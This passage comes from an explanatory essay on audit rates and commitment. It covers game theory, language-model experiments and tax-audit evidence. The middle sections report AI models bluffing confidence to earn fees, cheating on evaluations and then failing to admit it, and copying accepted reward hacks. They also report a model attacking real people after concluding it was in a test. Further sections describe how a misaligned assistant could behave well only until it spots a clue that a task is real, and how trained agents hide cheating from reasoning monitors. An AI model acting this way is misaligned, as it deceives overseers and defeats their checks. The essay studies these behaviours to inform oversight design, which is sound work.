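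In another case, the board can commit only within each period. In the example, the best equilibrium still has a deadline and a declining audit rate, and the board does better than with renegotiation because a caught executive can expect worse treatment than a fresh start. The board still has to fix its audit rate for the period before it hears the claim, and then pay for audits of claims it already believes.

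## How language models and other learning agents respond to audits

The agents in the models so far work out what each report will earn them and choose the one that earns the most. Whether a trained agent does the same may depend on whether it reads about its incentives in its instructions or experiences them during training.

Most experiments with language models state the incentives in the prompt, which is quick and cheap. They show whether a model can follow a stated incentive. The model's weights don't change during the experiment, so catching a lie changes only the text the model reads next. For the company with the coding agent, the incentives the agent encountered in training probably matter more, because the company rarely tells the agent what it would gain from a false report.

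### Claiming confidence to earn a fee

The experiment closest to the reputation models comes from *The Confidence Game*. A user has a task worth 1. She can do it herself at a cost of 0.5, or pay an AI agent 0.1 to try. The agent succeeds 85% of the time on easy tasks and 15% of the time on hard ones, and only the agent knows which kind the task is. It reports high or low confidence and collects the fee whenever the user delegates, even if it fails. Delegating is worthwhile when the chance of success is above 60%, so she wants to delegate only easy tasks. She doesn't know whether the agent is honest or strategic, or how often its tasks are easy.

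The game has no audits. The user learns about the agent only by delegating a task and seeing whether it succeeds. She doesn't see whether the agent's report was true. An agent that honestly reports high confidence can still fail, and one that bluffs on a hard task succeeds 15% of the time. The experiment therefore tests how a model manages its reputation, but it can't show how the model would react to a change in the audit rate.

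Honest reporting is not an equilibrium in this game. If the user expected every report to be honest, she would put every failure down to bad luck, and a strategic agent could bluff without harming its reputation. Over two rounds, the theory predicts how often a strategic agent bluffs on hard tasks:

- If the user's trust would survive a failure, the agent always bluffs.
- If one failure would end her trust, the agent compares today's fee with an 85% chance of losing the next one. It always bluffs when today's round counts for more than about 46% of its total payoff. A more patient agent bluffs only some of the time.

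The researchers gave this choice to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025. The prompt described the model as strategic and included its true chance of success, so a false report could not be an honest misjudgment. The prompt also included the user's beliefs and the weight of each round. They tested 100 combinations of beliefs and weights, each with 20 easy and 20 hard tasks. The model reported high confidence on 98% of easy tasks and 56% of hard ones. The table shows how often it bluffed on hard tasks, with the theory's predictions in brackets.

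| Weight of the current round | 5% | 25% | 45% | 65% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust would survive a failure | 55% (100%) | 64% (100%) | 58% (100%) | 75% (100%) |
| One failure would end trust | 57% (57%) | 59% (57%) | 53% (57%) | 69% (100%) |
| Too little trust for any report to pay | 38% | 50% | 46% | 53% |

The model bluffed more when the current round counted for 65%, as the theory predicts for an agent whose reputation is fragile. But its bluffing rose just as much when its reputation was safe, where the theory predicts no change. The close match at 57% is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the predictions for individual beliefs range from 14% to 93%, while the model's rates stayed between about 52% and 62%.

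The model's estimates explain much of the difference. Before each report, it wrote down the payoffs it expected from high and low confidence in both rounds. When the totals differed, it chose the report with the higher total 95% of the time. But it estimated only a 68% chance that the user would delegate after a high-confidence report in cases where delegation was certain, and it expected less than half of the next fee in cases where that fee was guaranteed. A model that made the same underestimates might lie to an auditor less often than it would in equilibrium.

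The results also depended on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only for the report, the model bluffed on 83% of hard tasks, and its bluffing depended on the weight of the current round but hardly on the user's trust. When they also asked it to predict the user's decision, the pattern reversed. Because the experiment tested only one model and the results were so sensitive to the prompt, it is weak evidence about how language models in general respond to reputation or patience.

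### What the bluffing costs the user

The researchers calculated that, because of this behavior, a user who takes reports at face value would lose 68% of the gains she would get from delegating to an honest agent. They attribute 71% of that loss to information that the reports no longer contain, which she could not recover even if she knew exactly how often the agent bluffs.

No user took part in the experiment, and the model made only first-round reports. The published figures match a calculation that assumes strategic agents bluff on every hard task in the second round, as the theory predicts. If they bluffed 56% of the time in both rounds, the loss would be closer to half the gains.

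In a further test, the same model answered real mathematics questions and estimated its chance of being right. When the researchers asked the questions outside the game, its average confidence was 82% and it answered 73% correctly. When they asked them inside the game, which gave the model an incentive to get the task, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 10 percentage points to 19. Among answers given with at least 90% confidence, the share that were correct fell from 87% to 74%.

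### Learners that check less after good behavior

Simulated agents can learn from payoffs instead of from a description. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) and *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) both define trust as checking a partner less often. In both, a trusting player checks every round until its partner has behaved well about three times, and then checks one round in four. If it finds bad behavior, it goes back to checking every round.

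Perret and colleagues simulate pairs of players who each choose to cooperate or defect, usually for about 50 rounds. Each player gains 1 from a round of mutual cooperation, and in the main example a check lowers the checking player's payoff by 0.25. Players tend to copy others with higher payoffs. When defecting is tempting, adding the trusting strategy increases cooperation, even though the researchers also add an exploiter, which cooperates until its partner relaxes its checking and then defects. They compare the exploiter to an AI system that behaves well until its developers stop watching closely.

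The exploiter does badly because the checks never stop completely. By the study's formulas, it can defect undetected for four rounds on average before a check exposes it, and it earns at most about 10 over the whole relationship, while two trusting players earn about 46 each. If trusting players checked only one round in 25, an exploiter could defect undetected for about 21 rounds, and the study finds less cooperation at that rate when defecting is tempting.

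Bashir and colleagues model users and AI developers, with each developer either safe or unsafe for ten rounds. A developer gains 4 for each round a user stays with it, but loses 0.5 a round if it is safe and 0.1, as a penalty, if it is unsafe. With a user who never checks, an unsafe developer therefore gets 3.9 a round and a safe one gets 3.5. A user who checks leaves an unsafe developer after one round, which reduces the developer's average payoff to 0.39 a round. Safe development therefore gives the higher payoff if more than about 11% of users check. But when developers are safe, users who never check always do better than users who do, so each user would rather leave the checking to others. This is the verifier's problem from the one-round game, extended to a population of users.

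In one set of simulations, 100 users and 100 developers learned by Q-learning, a method in which each learner estimates the payoff of every option and usually picks the one with the highest estimate. When checking was free, most developers became safe. When each check reduced the user's payoff by 1, more users stopped checking, but the remaining trusting users still gave developers a reason to be safe. When each check reduced it by 2, the strategies of checking every round and of relaxing after good behavior disappeared. Developers became unsafe, and users abandoned the technology.

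The speed of learning also mattered. When learners adjusted their estimates four times as fast, the collapse occurred once the cost reached 1.5. When they chose at random 10% of the time instead of 1%, 56% of developers were still safe at a cost of 2, partly because random choice kept some users checking. In another version, where successful strategies spread through the population, a cost of 0.5 led to cycles in which users stopped checking, developers became unsafe, and users started checking again.

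The two studies seem to disagree about whether less checking is harmful because they change different things. Bashir and colleagues find a collapse when they raise the cost of each check, while Perret and colleagues find an improvement when players can check less often at a given cost. Perret and colleagues' trusting player makes about 15 checks in 50 rounds, so it can continue at costs that are too high for a player that checks every round. When checks become very expensive, constant defection becomes the most common strategy in their model too. In Bashir and colleagues' population model, strategies that relax their checks also increase the use of AI.

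Both studies fix the trusting player's checking rate at one round in four, and a player can reduce it only by switching to another strategy. The fixed rate works like a small built-in commitment, so neither study shows that a verifier would keep checking if it could decide afresh each round. Perret and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the rate themselves and suggest letting it evolve.

### Changing the audit rate for language models

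In *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) varied the audit rate. One GPT-4.1 agent, the trader, proposes a trade with up to four claims about it, such as its purpose and whether its risk is within the limit. Another GPT-4.1 agent, the risk manager, audits the claims with a probability between 0 and 100% and decides whether to approve the trade. The trader gains 1 from an approved trade and loses 2 if an audit finds a violation.

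The audit rate made almost no difference to safety. Fewer than 1% of approved trades broke the rules at every audit rate, including zero, so audits had almost nothing to deter. For borderline trades, more auditing only reduced the two agents' combined payoff, from 1.64 with no audits to 1.54 with constant ones. The claims mattered much more. The manager approved over 96% of compliant borderline trades when it had the claims, but at most about 9% when it didn't. Its rules required it to reject borderline proposals that it could not verify.

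Bańka and Chudziak also raised the trader's gain to 2 and lowered its loss to 1, while the manager audited 30% of proposals. By their own incentive formula, even perfect audits would have had to cover 67% of proposals to deter lying, so a strategic trader would have lied. Yet only 0.4% of approved trades broke the rules. Bańka and Chudziak credit the audits, but GPT-4.1 was probably truthful for other reasons, such as its earlier training. About a fifth of the audits found a problem, but if these problems had been hidden violations, the 70% of proposals that were not audited would have led to far more bad approvals.

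Each trade is a separate game, so the trader cannot build up a record that lowers the audit rate. Zhang and colleagues' models played several rounds, but the audit rule stayed the same. These experiments therefore do not show whether a language model would report honestly until clean audits made further audits rare, and then start to lie. A test would need a model that remembers earlier rounds and a verifier that audits less as clean audits accumulate.

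### Models that suspect a test

A strategic agent would prefer to lie only in rounds without an audit, so it matters whether models can tell when they are being tested. The models Li and colleagues studied often could when asked. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which examines models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that some of these properties are weakening faster than they had expected.

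A model that suspects a test during most tests can't necessarily tell tests from real use, because it may be just as suspicious during real use. Suppose a model suspects a test in 90% of tests. If it also did so in 90% of real tasks, its suspicion would carry no information. If it did so in only 5% of real tasks, and tests and real tasks were equally common, its suspicion would be right about 95% of the time.

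A model's suspicion that it is being tested can change its answers. Kovařík and colleagues give an early example, reproducing the reasoning of Claude 3.7 after it had read that a high score in biology would prevent its deployment. The model planned to give some wrong answers, but then reasoned that this looked like a test of whether it would do so, and gave the correct ones.

Their models also show that even a rare clue about whether a task is a test can matter a lot. Suppose a company gives a coding assistant 1,000 tests and uses it for 10,000 real tasks only if it writes no insecure code in the tests. A misaligned assistant gains only from writing insecure code in real use. If it can't tell tests from real tasks, its best strategy is to write insecure code in about one of every 1,000 tasks. It then has a 37% chance of passing every test, and if it passes, it writes insecure code in about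 ten real tasks.

Now suppose that 5% of real tasks contain a clue that never appears in a test. If the assistant behaves well until it sees the clue, it passes every test and then writes insecure code 500 times. More tests would not catch it. Under these assumptions, waiting for a clue is the assistant's best strategy if more than about one in 1,000 real tasks contains one.

Random audits of finished work give the agent fewer clues about whether its work will be audited. But if the company always audits certain kinds of task, the agent can use the kind of task as a clue.

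A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also be wrong, and it doesn't always lead to better behavior. In July 2026, during one of AISI's security tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations that recreated the situation. In them, the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. The strategic agent in the theory behaves better when it expects a check, but Mythos 5 treated the idea that it was in a test as a reason to go ahead. Thinking it is in a test is therefore different, for a model, from expecting that someone will check its work and act on the result.

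Asking a model afterwards whether it cheated cannot reliably replace an audit. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that AISI ran five leading models 475 times each. All five cheated in some runs, and when asked about it, models admitted to wrongdoing less than half the time. The models in Ghosh's experiment, by contrast, disclosed their special case in every final report. The tasks and questions differed, so a good record of disclosure in one setting may not carry over to another. AISI describes its cheating figures as lower bounds because its monitor may have missed some cases.

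### Cheating that spreads after a rejection

In the reputation models, catching a lie hurts the agent that told it and warns the verifier. When many agents share a record of their work, the others can also learn how to cheat from an agent that was caught. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave language-model agents programming problems with a faulty test that only forbidden code could pass. An honest agent could report the fault or submit correct code that failed the test. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated.

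Vaid then let agents read a record of their teammates' code, with each entry marked as accepted or rejected. The share of agents that cheated rose from 4% when the record held only honest work to 94% when it included an accepted cheat. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that saw these cheats in the record still cheated.

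Vaid suggests two explanations. Agents may take the word "accepted" as permission, and the record also shows them code that passes the test. An audit that reverses the acceptance withdraws the permission, but agents can still see the code. A company that makes its audits visible to hold itself to its plan could therefore publish the date and result of each audit without the exposed code.

A warning can help more than a rejection. When an honest agent posted a warning that named the faulty test and repeated the rule, the number of cheating agents fell from 54 of 84 to 18. But once the record showed a cheat as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning. Vaid changed what agents saw but not the consequences of cheating, so the results don't contradict the theory that frequent enough audits with a penalty deter lying.

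The effect mostly disappeared when a new session began. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat in the record for their first problem cheated on 70% of second problems in the same conversation, even though the second record was empty. The rate was 32% for agents whose first record was also empty, and 39% for new agents that took over with only the notes of an agent that had seen a cheat.

Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where the record showed an accepted cheat. Most of the other detailed results come from one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Vaid thinks differences in alignment training may partly explain why Claude behaved differently.

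### Incentives met in training

Vaid's agents had fixed weights, like the other language models in these experiments. A check used in training can change the model itself, though not always as its designers intended. Vaid cites Baker and colleagues (2025), who trained coding agents with a reward that depended partly on a monitor reading the agents' reasoning. Under strong training pressure, the agents kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid their intention. Vaid also cites Mitrani Hadida and colleagues (2026), who found that models concealed their cheating even when the penalty applied only to their final actions, and that the hidden cheating carried over to new tasks.

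The agents responded to the checks, as the theory predicts, but changed only what the checks could detect. The basic model rules this out by assuming that audits are perfect. Kovařík and colleagues allow for it in a version of their testing game, where a misaligned agent can behave well, misbehave openly, or "pretend", which means pursuing its own aims as far as it can without any risk of detection. Because pretending earns the agent more than behaving well and looks the same to the evaluator, the agent never truly behaves well. The Q-learning agents could not pretend, because each chose from a short list of strategies that the researchers had written.

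Concealment also raises the audit rate needed to deter lying. In the running example, auditing 20% of reports is enough if the audits are perfect. If the agent learns to hide its lies so well that an audit exposes only one in four, the company has to audit 80% of reports. If an audit exposes fewer than one in five, even auditing every report will not deter the agent.

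## Ways to bind a verifier to its audits, and what they are worth

In the one-round game, commitment cut the company's loss from 1 to 0.2 a round, so a device that holds the company to its audit plan is worth up to 0.8 a round. A reputation for vigilance can hold the company to its plan, but only if the agent notices skipped audits. The devices in this section work mainly through budgets, contracts and automatic rules.

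### Paying for audits in advance

The company can remove its temptation to skip audits by paying for them before the reports arrive. Suppose it expects 1,000 reports and buys slightly more than 200 audits that it can't resell or use for anything else. Each audit then costs nothing extra to carry out, so the company is willing to do it even if it expects every report to be true. The agent faces an audit rate just above 20% and tells the truth. The company spends about 0.2 per report, as it would with full commitment.

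Prepayment works less well if the audits have resale value. If the company could return unused audits for a refund of 0.5 each, it would again weigh that refund against the harm an audit prevents. False reports would settle at 5%, and the loss would be about 0.6 per report. Engineers' time is easy to divert to other work, so setting it aside binds the company less than paying a fixed fee to an outside testing firm.

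The budget also has to match the number of reports. If 1,300 reports arrive, the same audits cover only about 15% of them, and the agent lies every time. *Efficient Committed Budget for Implementing Target Audit Probability for Many Inspectees* (Yim, 2009) addresses how to choose a budget in advance to reach a target audit rate.

### Giving the decision to a manager

The company could instead hand its audits to a manager who gains nothing by saving money on them. Melumad and Mookherjee (1989), in *Delegation as Commitment*, study a government that can commit only to totals, because the public cannot verify how it divides its audit budget among taxpayers. They show that the government can do as well as with full commitment if it delegates audit policy to a manager whose pay depends on those totals. Committing directly to the same totals does not achieve this, probably because the government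 can still choose whom to audit, and will choose the taxpayers it expects to recover the most from.

In the running example, the company could pay the manager only if audits reach 200 for every 1,000 reports. This arrangement requires a count that neither of them can falsify and a contract that the company can't quietly cancel after a run of clean audits. It also works best with a single manager. In *Decentralized Deterrence, with an Application to Labor Tax Auditing* (2012; journal version 2013), Di Porto, Persico and Sahuguet point out that when many auditors share the work, each has a negligible effect on the totals, so pay based on totals gives them little incentive.

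### Paying auditors for the lies they catch

A bonus for each false report found gives every auditor an incentive to audit. Suppose an engineer bears the audit cost of 1 and receives the bonus. If the bonus is 10, the same as the harm from a false report, the engineer audits only when at least 10% of reports are false, just as the company would. If the bonus is 100, the engineer is willing to audit when 1% are false, so the agent lies in only 1% of rounds. The company then pays an average of 0.2 a round in bonuses and loses 0.08 to undetected lies. The total of 0.28 is close to the loss with full commitment.

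The large bonus works because it makes a catch worth more to the engineer than to the company, but this also creates problems. After each catch, the company owes 100 for a discovery that saved it 10, so it has a reason to dispute the claim. The engineer earns nothing from an honest agent and therefore prefers that the agent sometimes cheat. An unscrupulous engineer might plant faults.

Di Porto and colleagues give the example of a tax authority that audits only firms reporting less than a threshold. Under this rule, no firm below the threshold cheats, and all the firms that cheat report exactly the threshold. Auditors paid for the evasion they find would earn nothing by auditing below the threshold, so they would audit the firms at the threshold instead, and the plan would fail. Auditors with no reward would not make the effort.

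How the bonus is calculated also matters. In another of Di Porto and colleagues' examples, firms' true tax bases are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and half of the firms always report honestly. The tax rate is 50%, the fine is 50% of the hidden amount, and auditors can check 10% of firms. Revenue is 0.174 per firm if auditors earn a share of the evasion they find, and 0.179 if they earn a flat reward for each cheat they find, because they then no longer concentrate on firms that report large amounts.

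The cutoff rule would raise even less in this example, 0.170 by the paper's figures, because half of its audits would go to firms that are honest anyway. An authority that can commit could always copy the pattern that the auditors produce on their own, so the ability to commit does no harm here. But an authority that commits to a badly chosen plan can do worse than one that doesn't commit.

### Separating planners from auditors

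A verifier can also have one group plan the audits and another carry them out. The Italian social security agency INPS, whose data Di Porto and colleagues use, does roughly this. Its top management issues guidelines that direct auditors in each region to particular types of business, such as truckers or ice-cream parlors. The auditors receive a fixed wage and a regional bonus that the agency has never withheld, so they have little personal reason to depart from the guidelines.

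This did not produce the cutoff plan. As the next sections show, INPS's results look like those of auditors who try to catch as many cheats as possible, which suggests the planners had that aim too. Separation helps only if the planners neither pay for the audits nor have to justify them by how many cheats they catch. Even then, whoever sets the budget can undermine the plan. Di Porto and colleagues cite a model by Sanchez and Sobel in which a government underfunds an auditor whose aims differ from its own.

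If the auditor is a program that re-runs tests, pay is irrelevant, but it matters who can change the audit rate in its settings. A company could give this power only to a security team that does not pay for the computing time.

### Public draws and fixed orders

A public random draw can show which reports were due for an audit. The company and the agent's vendor could base the draw on a number that an outside body publishes after the agent has reported. The company could also agree to pay a penalty for each audit it misses. A penalty slightly above the audit cost of 1 is enough if outsiders notice every missed audit, but it has to exceed 2 if they notice only half. A public record of draws and results doesn't show how thorough each audit was, so the company could save money by running only a token test.

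*Optimal Regulation and Information Institutions with Hidden Network Equilibria* (Jaag, 2026) assumes that a regulator can legally commit to random audits and compares them with signed certification of the facts. For a coding agent, certification could be a signed test log from a machine that the agent cannot alter. A company would pay up to 1 per report for such a log if it couldn't commit to audits, but no more than 0.2 if it could.

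A verifier with limited capacity needs a different rule. *Making the Most of Limited Government Capacity* (2021) considers a government that lets taxpayers settle for a fixed price, audits only those who refuse, and commits to the order in which it will audit them. Suppose it can audit one of ten taxpayers, and each would rather settle than face a certain audit. If it chose at random and nobody settled, each would face a one-in-ten chance of an audit. With a known order, the first taxpayer is certain to be audited if they refuse, so they settle. The next taxpayer is then first in line and settles for the same reason, and so on until all ten have settled.

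This rule doesn't require the government to audit anyone it believes has complied. But if the taxpayer at the front can't settle, the government uses its only audit on that case and can't audit the other nine.

### A bad outcome for skipping an audit

*Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment* (Ahmadzadeh, 2026) shows that a verifier may not need to commit to auditing if it can commit to what happens when it doesn't audit. In the model, a regulator sets a pollution limit for a firm. Only the firm knows the strictest limit under which it would keep operating, which is the limit the regulator wants to set. Clean firms therefore have a reason to pretend to be dirty. An inspection reveals the firm's true limit at a cost. There are no fines or subsidies, and a firm can refuse the limit it is given and shut down, which leaves both sides with nothing.

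Suppose the regulator plans to inspect every firm that asks for a laxer limit. If only firms that need the laxer limit ask for it, the regulator will want to skip the inspection and grant the request. To prevent this, it commits to a rule that any firm that asks but is not inspected gets a limit so strict that the firm shuts down. Skipping an inspection would then save the cost of inspecting but lose the whole benefit of the firm's operation, so the regulator will inspect whenever that benefit is larger than the cost.

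For a coding agent, the company could use a release system that blocks selected changes until the re-run results arrive. Skipping the re-run would save 1 but lose the value of the finished work. The weak point is the manual override, because near a deadline the company and the vendor would both prefer to release the work. Similarly, the regulator and the firm would both gain by agreeing on a workable limit, but Ahmadzadeh's model excludes such agreements.

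The device therefore replaces a commitment to audit with a commitment to the consequences of an audit, which may be easier to keep. Ahmadzadeh cites the US Environmental Protection Agency. Its emission standards are part of federal law, but Congress decides its enforcement budget each year, so the agency cannot promise to inspect a fixed share of firms.

The regulator in the model gains nothing from random inspections, for the same reason that random dates saved nothing in Achim and Knoepfle's model. A release system that itself selected a random fifth of reports to block could avoid this limit, because the company would no longer make the choice.

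### Commitment to limits or to inspections

An example with three types of firm shows why commitment to inspections alone can be worth less than commitment to limits alone.

| Type of firm | Number | Strictest workable limit | Benefit to the regulator at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100 | 1 | 10 |
| Medium | 100 | 2 | 8 |
| Dirty | 900 | 3 | 3 |

An inspection costs 4. A limit one unit laxer than a firm needs costs the regulator 10, and a limit two units laxer costs 25.

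A regulator that can commit to limits gives clean firms a limit of 1 without inspecting them. It inspects medium firms and gives them a limit of 2. Inspecting a dirty firm would cost more than the firm is worth, so the regulator offers dirty firms a limit of 1, which they refuse. Its total benefit is 1,400.

If the regulator can commit only to inspections, it has to choose one limit for the clean and dirty firms, since both ask for no inspection. It would relax the limit to 3, because it would lose 2,500 on the clean firms but gain 2,700 on the dirty ones. The medium firms would then stop asking for inspections too, and the total would fall to 1,000. To keep the strict limit credible, the regulator has to inspect 67 dirty firms and let them operate, at a loss of 1 each. The total is then 1,333, because the remaining 833 dirty firms are too few to make relaxing the limit worthwhile.

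Ahmadzadeh proves more generally that commitment to inspections alone is never better than commitment to limits alone. The two are equally good if every type of firm is worth inspecting. In that case, it is also enough to require the regulator to inspect any firm that asks for an inspection. A company could adopt a similar rule by paying a low price for unaudited work and a higher one if the vendor asks for an audit and passes.

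The European Union's emissions trading system had this weakness in its first phase, from 2005 to 2007. As Ahmadzadeh describes, accredited auditors had to verify emissions, but governments gave in to industry pressure and handed out too many free allowances. The carbon price fell almost to zero.

A regulator that can commit to both does better than either, as long as the best plan without random inspections inspects some firms. It inspects the middle group at random, and if an inspection shows that a firm told the truth, it rewards the firm with a laxer limit than the firm needs. A clean firm that poses as a dirtier one never receives this reward, because it gains only if it escapes inspection. But the regulator must then grant a limit it knows is too lax, which it would refuse to do without commitment.

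### Lighter work as a reward for clean audits

In *Trust with Evidence* (Ahmadzadeh, 2026), the reward for clean audits is a lighter workload. The main example is an immigration authority that employs a visa officer at a fixed wage. Finding out whether an applicant qualifies takes effort, and the officer may also prefer one decision regardless of the facts. The authority can audit a file to see what the officer found out, reduce the officer's workload, or fire the officer.

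Suppose the officer has no bias, earns 1 per round, loses 0.5 by working and has a discount factor of 0.9. If the officer must always work, the authority has to audit 11.1% of decisions to make shirking unprofitable. If the officer can instead stop working on full pay after passing four audits, the formulas give these audit rates:

| Clean audits still needed | Audit rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 10.4% |
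| 3 | 9.7% |
| 2 | 8.3% |
| 1 | 5.6% |

With each clean audit, the officer has more to lose from being fired, so fewer audits are needed. The authority gives the reward once, but the prospect of it reduces the number of audits needed in every earlier round. Ahmadzadeh calls this "snowballing" and finds that some reduction in workload is always worthwhile, however cheap audits are. When audits are cheaper, the officer has to pass more of them before the workload is reduced.

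Permanent retirement on full pay requires commitment, because the authority would rather fire an officer who will never work again. The threat of firing is credible without commitment, because an officer who expects to be fired has no reason to work, and the authority prefers to fire an officer it expects not to work. A partly reduced workload is also credible without commitment, as long as the officer still works often enough that the relationship is worth more to the authority than an audit costs. Both sides learn from a public draw when an audit is due, and the relationship ends if the authority skips one.

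If the officer's bias is strong enough, the authority eventually fires even an officer who has always complied. The authority audits only the decisions the officer prefers, and each one it does not audit moves the officer closer to dismissal. For a coding agent with a strong incentive to report "passed", a long run of unaudited "passed" reports would count against it even if all of them were true.

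Vendor staff value a lighter workload, but it is a reward for a language model only if training has made the model value it. The company would also have to give the agent tasks whose results the company doesn't rely on, since it expects the agent to put no effort into them.

### Italian labor tax audits

Di Porto and colleagues estimate what commitment would be worth to INPS, which checks whether firms pay the labor taxes they owe. They use 176,230 audits from 2000 to 2005 that the agency began at its own discretion.

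They first test whether the agency behaves like a verifier without commitment. An auditor who wants to catch as many cheats as possible moves from groups of firms where audits have a low success rate to groups where they have a high one. The firms respond, and in equilibrium the success rate is the same in every group that auditors check. Among firms reporting ten or fewer employees, about 90% of the sample, industry and reported size explained only about 1% of the variation in success. The rates were not exactly equal, since audits of small transport firms succeeded much more often than the rest. Larger firms fit the theory less well, with a success rate of 54% compared with 40% for small firms.

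Di Porto and colleagues then fit a model to the data and calculate how much revenue the cutoff rule would raise with the same number of audits. They estimate the gain at about 5% of revenue. Their detailed figures imply about 4% for the smallest firms and 2% for the two larger groups.

The gain is small because there is little evasion to prevent. By the model's estimates, 62% of small firms are honest and the others report 83% of what they should. INPS already collects 94% of what it would receive from these firms if all were honest, and the cutoff rule would recover about 60% of the remaining 6%.

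The estimate could understate evasion for two reasons. The model assumes audits are perfect, so a firm that successfully hides its evasion counts as honest. Di Porto and colleagues also convert the money owed into missing employees by dividing it by a full salary, although labor taxes are only about 40% of a salary. Correcting the conversion alone would lower the 94% to about 89%, which would still limit the possible gain to about 12%. But an audit can cover more than one year of unpaid taxes, which would make the true yearly evasion smaller.

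Zilberman estimates that an optimal audit scheme would raise net revenue from a different group, nonfarm sole proprietors, by at least 59%, a much larger figure. The estimate compares actual practice with the best possible scheme, so it may include gains from better targeting as well as from commitment.

### What happens when audits become more likely

Field experiments can test whether people respond to a credible promise of audits. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. Some villages learned in advance that government auditors were certain to check their project, when the usual chance was 4%. This reduced the share of spending that went missing by eight percentage points. The experiment shows that a large, credible increase in the audit rate can reduce losses, though it did not eliminate them. It doesn't measure the value of committing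 to a given audit rate when the rate itself stays the same, and that commitment is the source of the gain in the one-round game.

People may also respond to audits for reasons that the theory leaves out. Bergolo and coauthors (2023) found that information about audits increased tax compliance, but not in the way the standard economic model predicts. They suggest that the information frightened people and led them to neglect the actual probability of an audit. For people who respond this way, the exact audit rate matters less.

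Past audits can also affect later reports. Mazzolini, Pagani and Santoro compared audited Italian taxpayers with similar unaudited ones. Audits led to a lasting increase in reported income, except when the auditors found nothing more to collect. Some taxpayers in that group were presumably honest already, while others may have learned that auditors could miss their evasion.

### Why the gain can be both small and large

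In the one-round game, commitment reduces the company's loss by 80%, while in Italy it increases revenue by about 5%. Much of the difference arises because the first figure is a percentage of the loss and the second is a percentage of revenue. Suppose a true report is worth 10 to the company. Leaving out the cost of audits, which is the same with or without commitment, the company receives 9.2 per report without commitment and 10 with it. Commitment therefore increases what the company receives by 8.7%, which is the figure to compare with Italy's 5%.

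The honest firms are only part of the remaining explanation. In the one-round game, the value of commitment starts to fall only when trust passes 0.9, so a 62% share of honest agents would not reduce it. The Italian losses are low mainly because a typical cheating firm hides only about a sixth of its tax base, whereas a coding agent that falsely reports "passed" may hide the failure of the whole task.

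Italian firms also behave as if the penalty were far harsher than the law provides. The legal fine is 33% of the sum evaded, which at a tax rate of 40% gives a deterrence rate of about 55%. INPS audits only about 2% of small firms a year. To explain why small firms evade so little, Di Porto and colleagues have to assume that these firms act as if getting caught cost almost seven times the sum evaded, which lowers the deterrence rate to 5.5%.

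A learned agent might also overreact to audits. In Ghosh's experiment, one sentence about an AI reviewer cut a model's cheating by more than half. This reaction will probably weaken if later training rewards false reports that escape an audit, and commitment to the actual audit rate will then matter more.

The Italian average also comes from many firms that decide separately, so honest firms offset dishonest ones every year. A company that uses one model for all its tasks has no such offset. Commitment gains the company nothing if the model reports honestly whether or not anyone audits it, but if the model is strategic, the company bears the full loss on every task until it discovers this.
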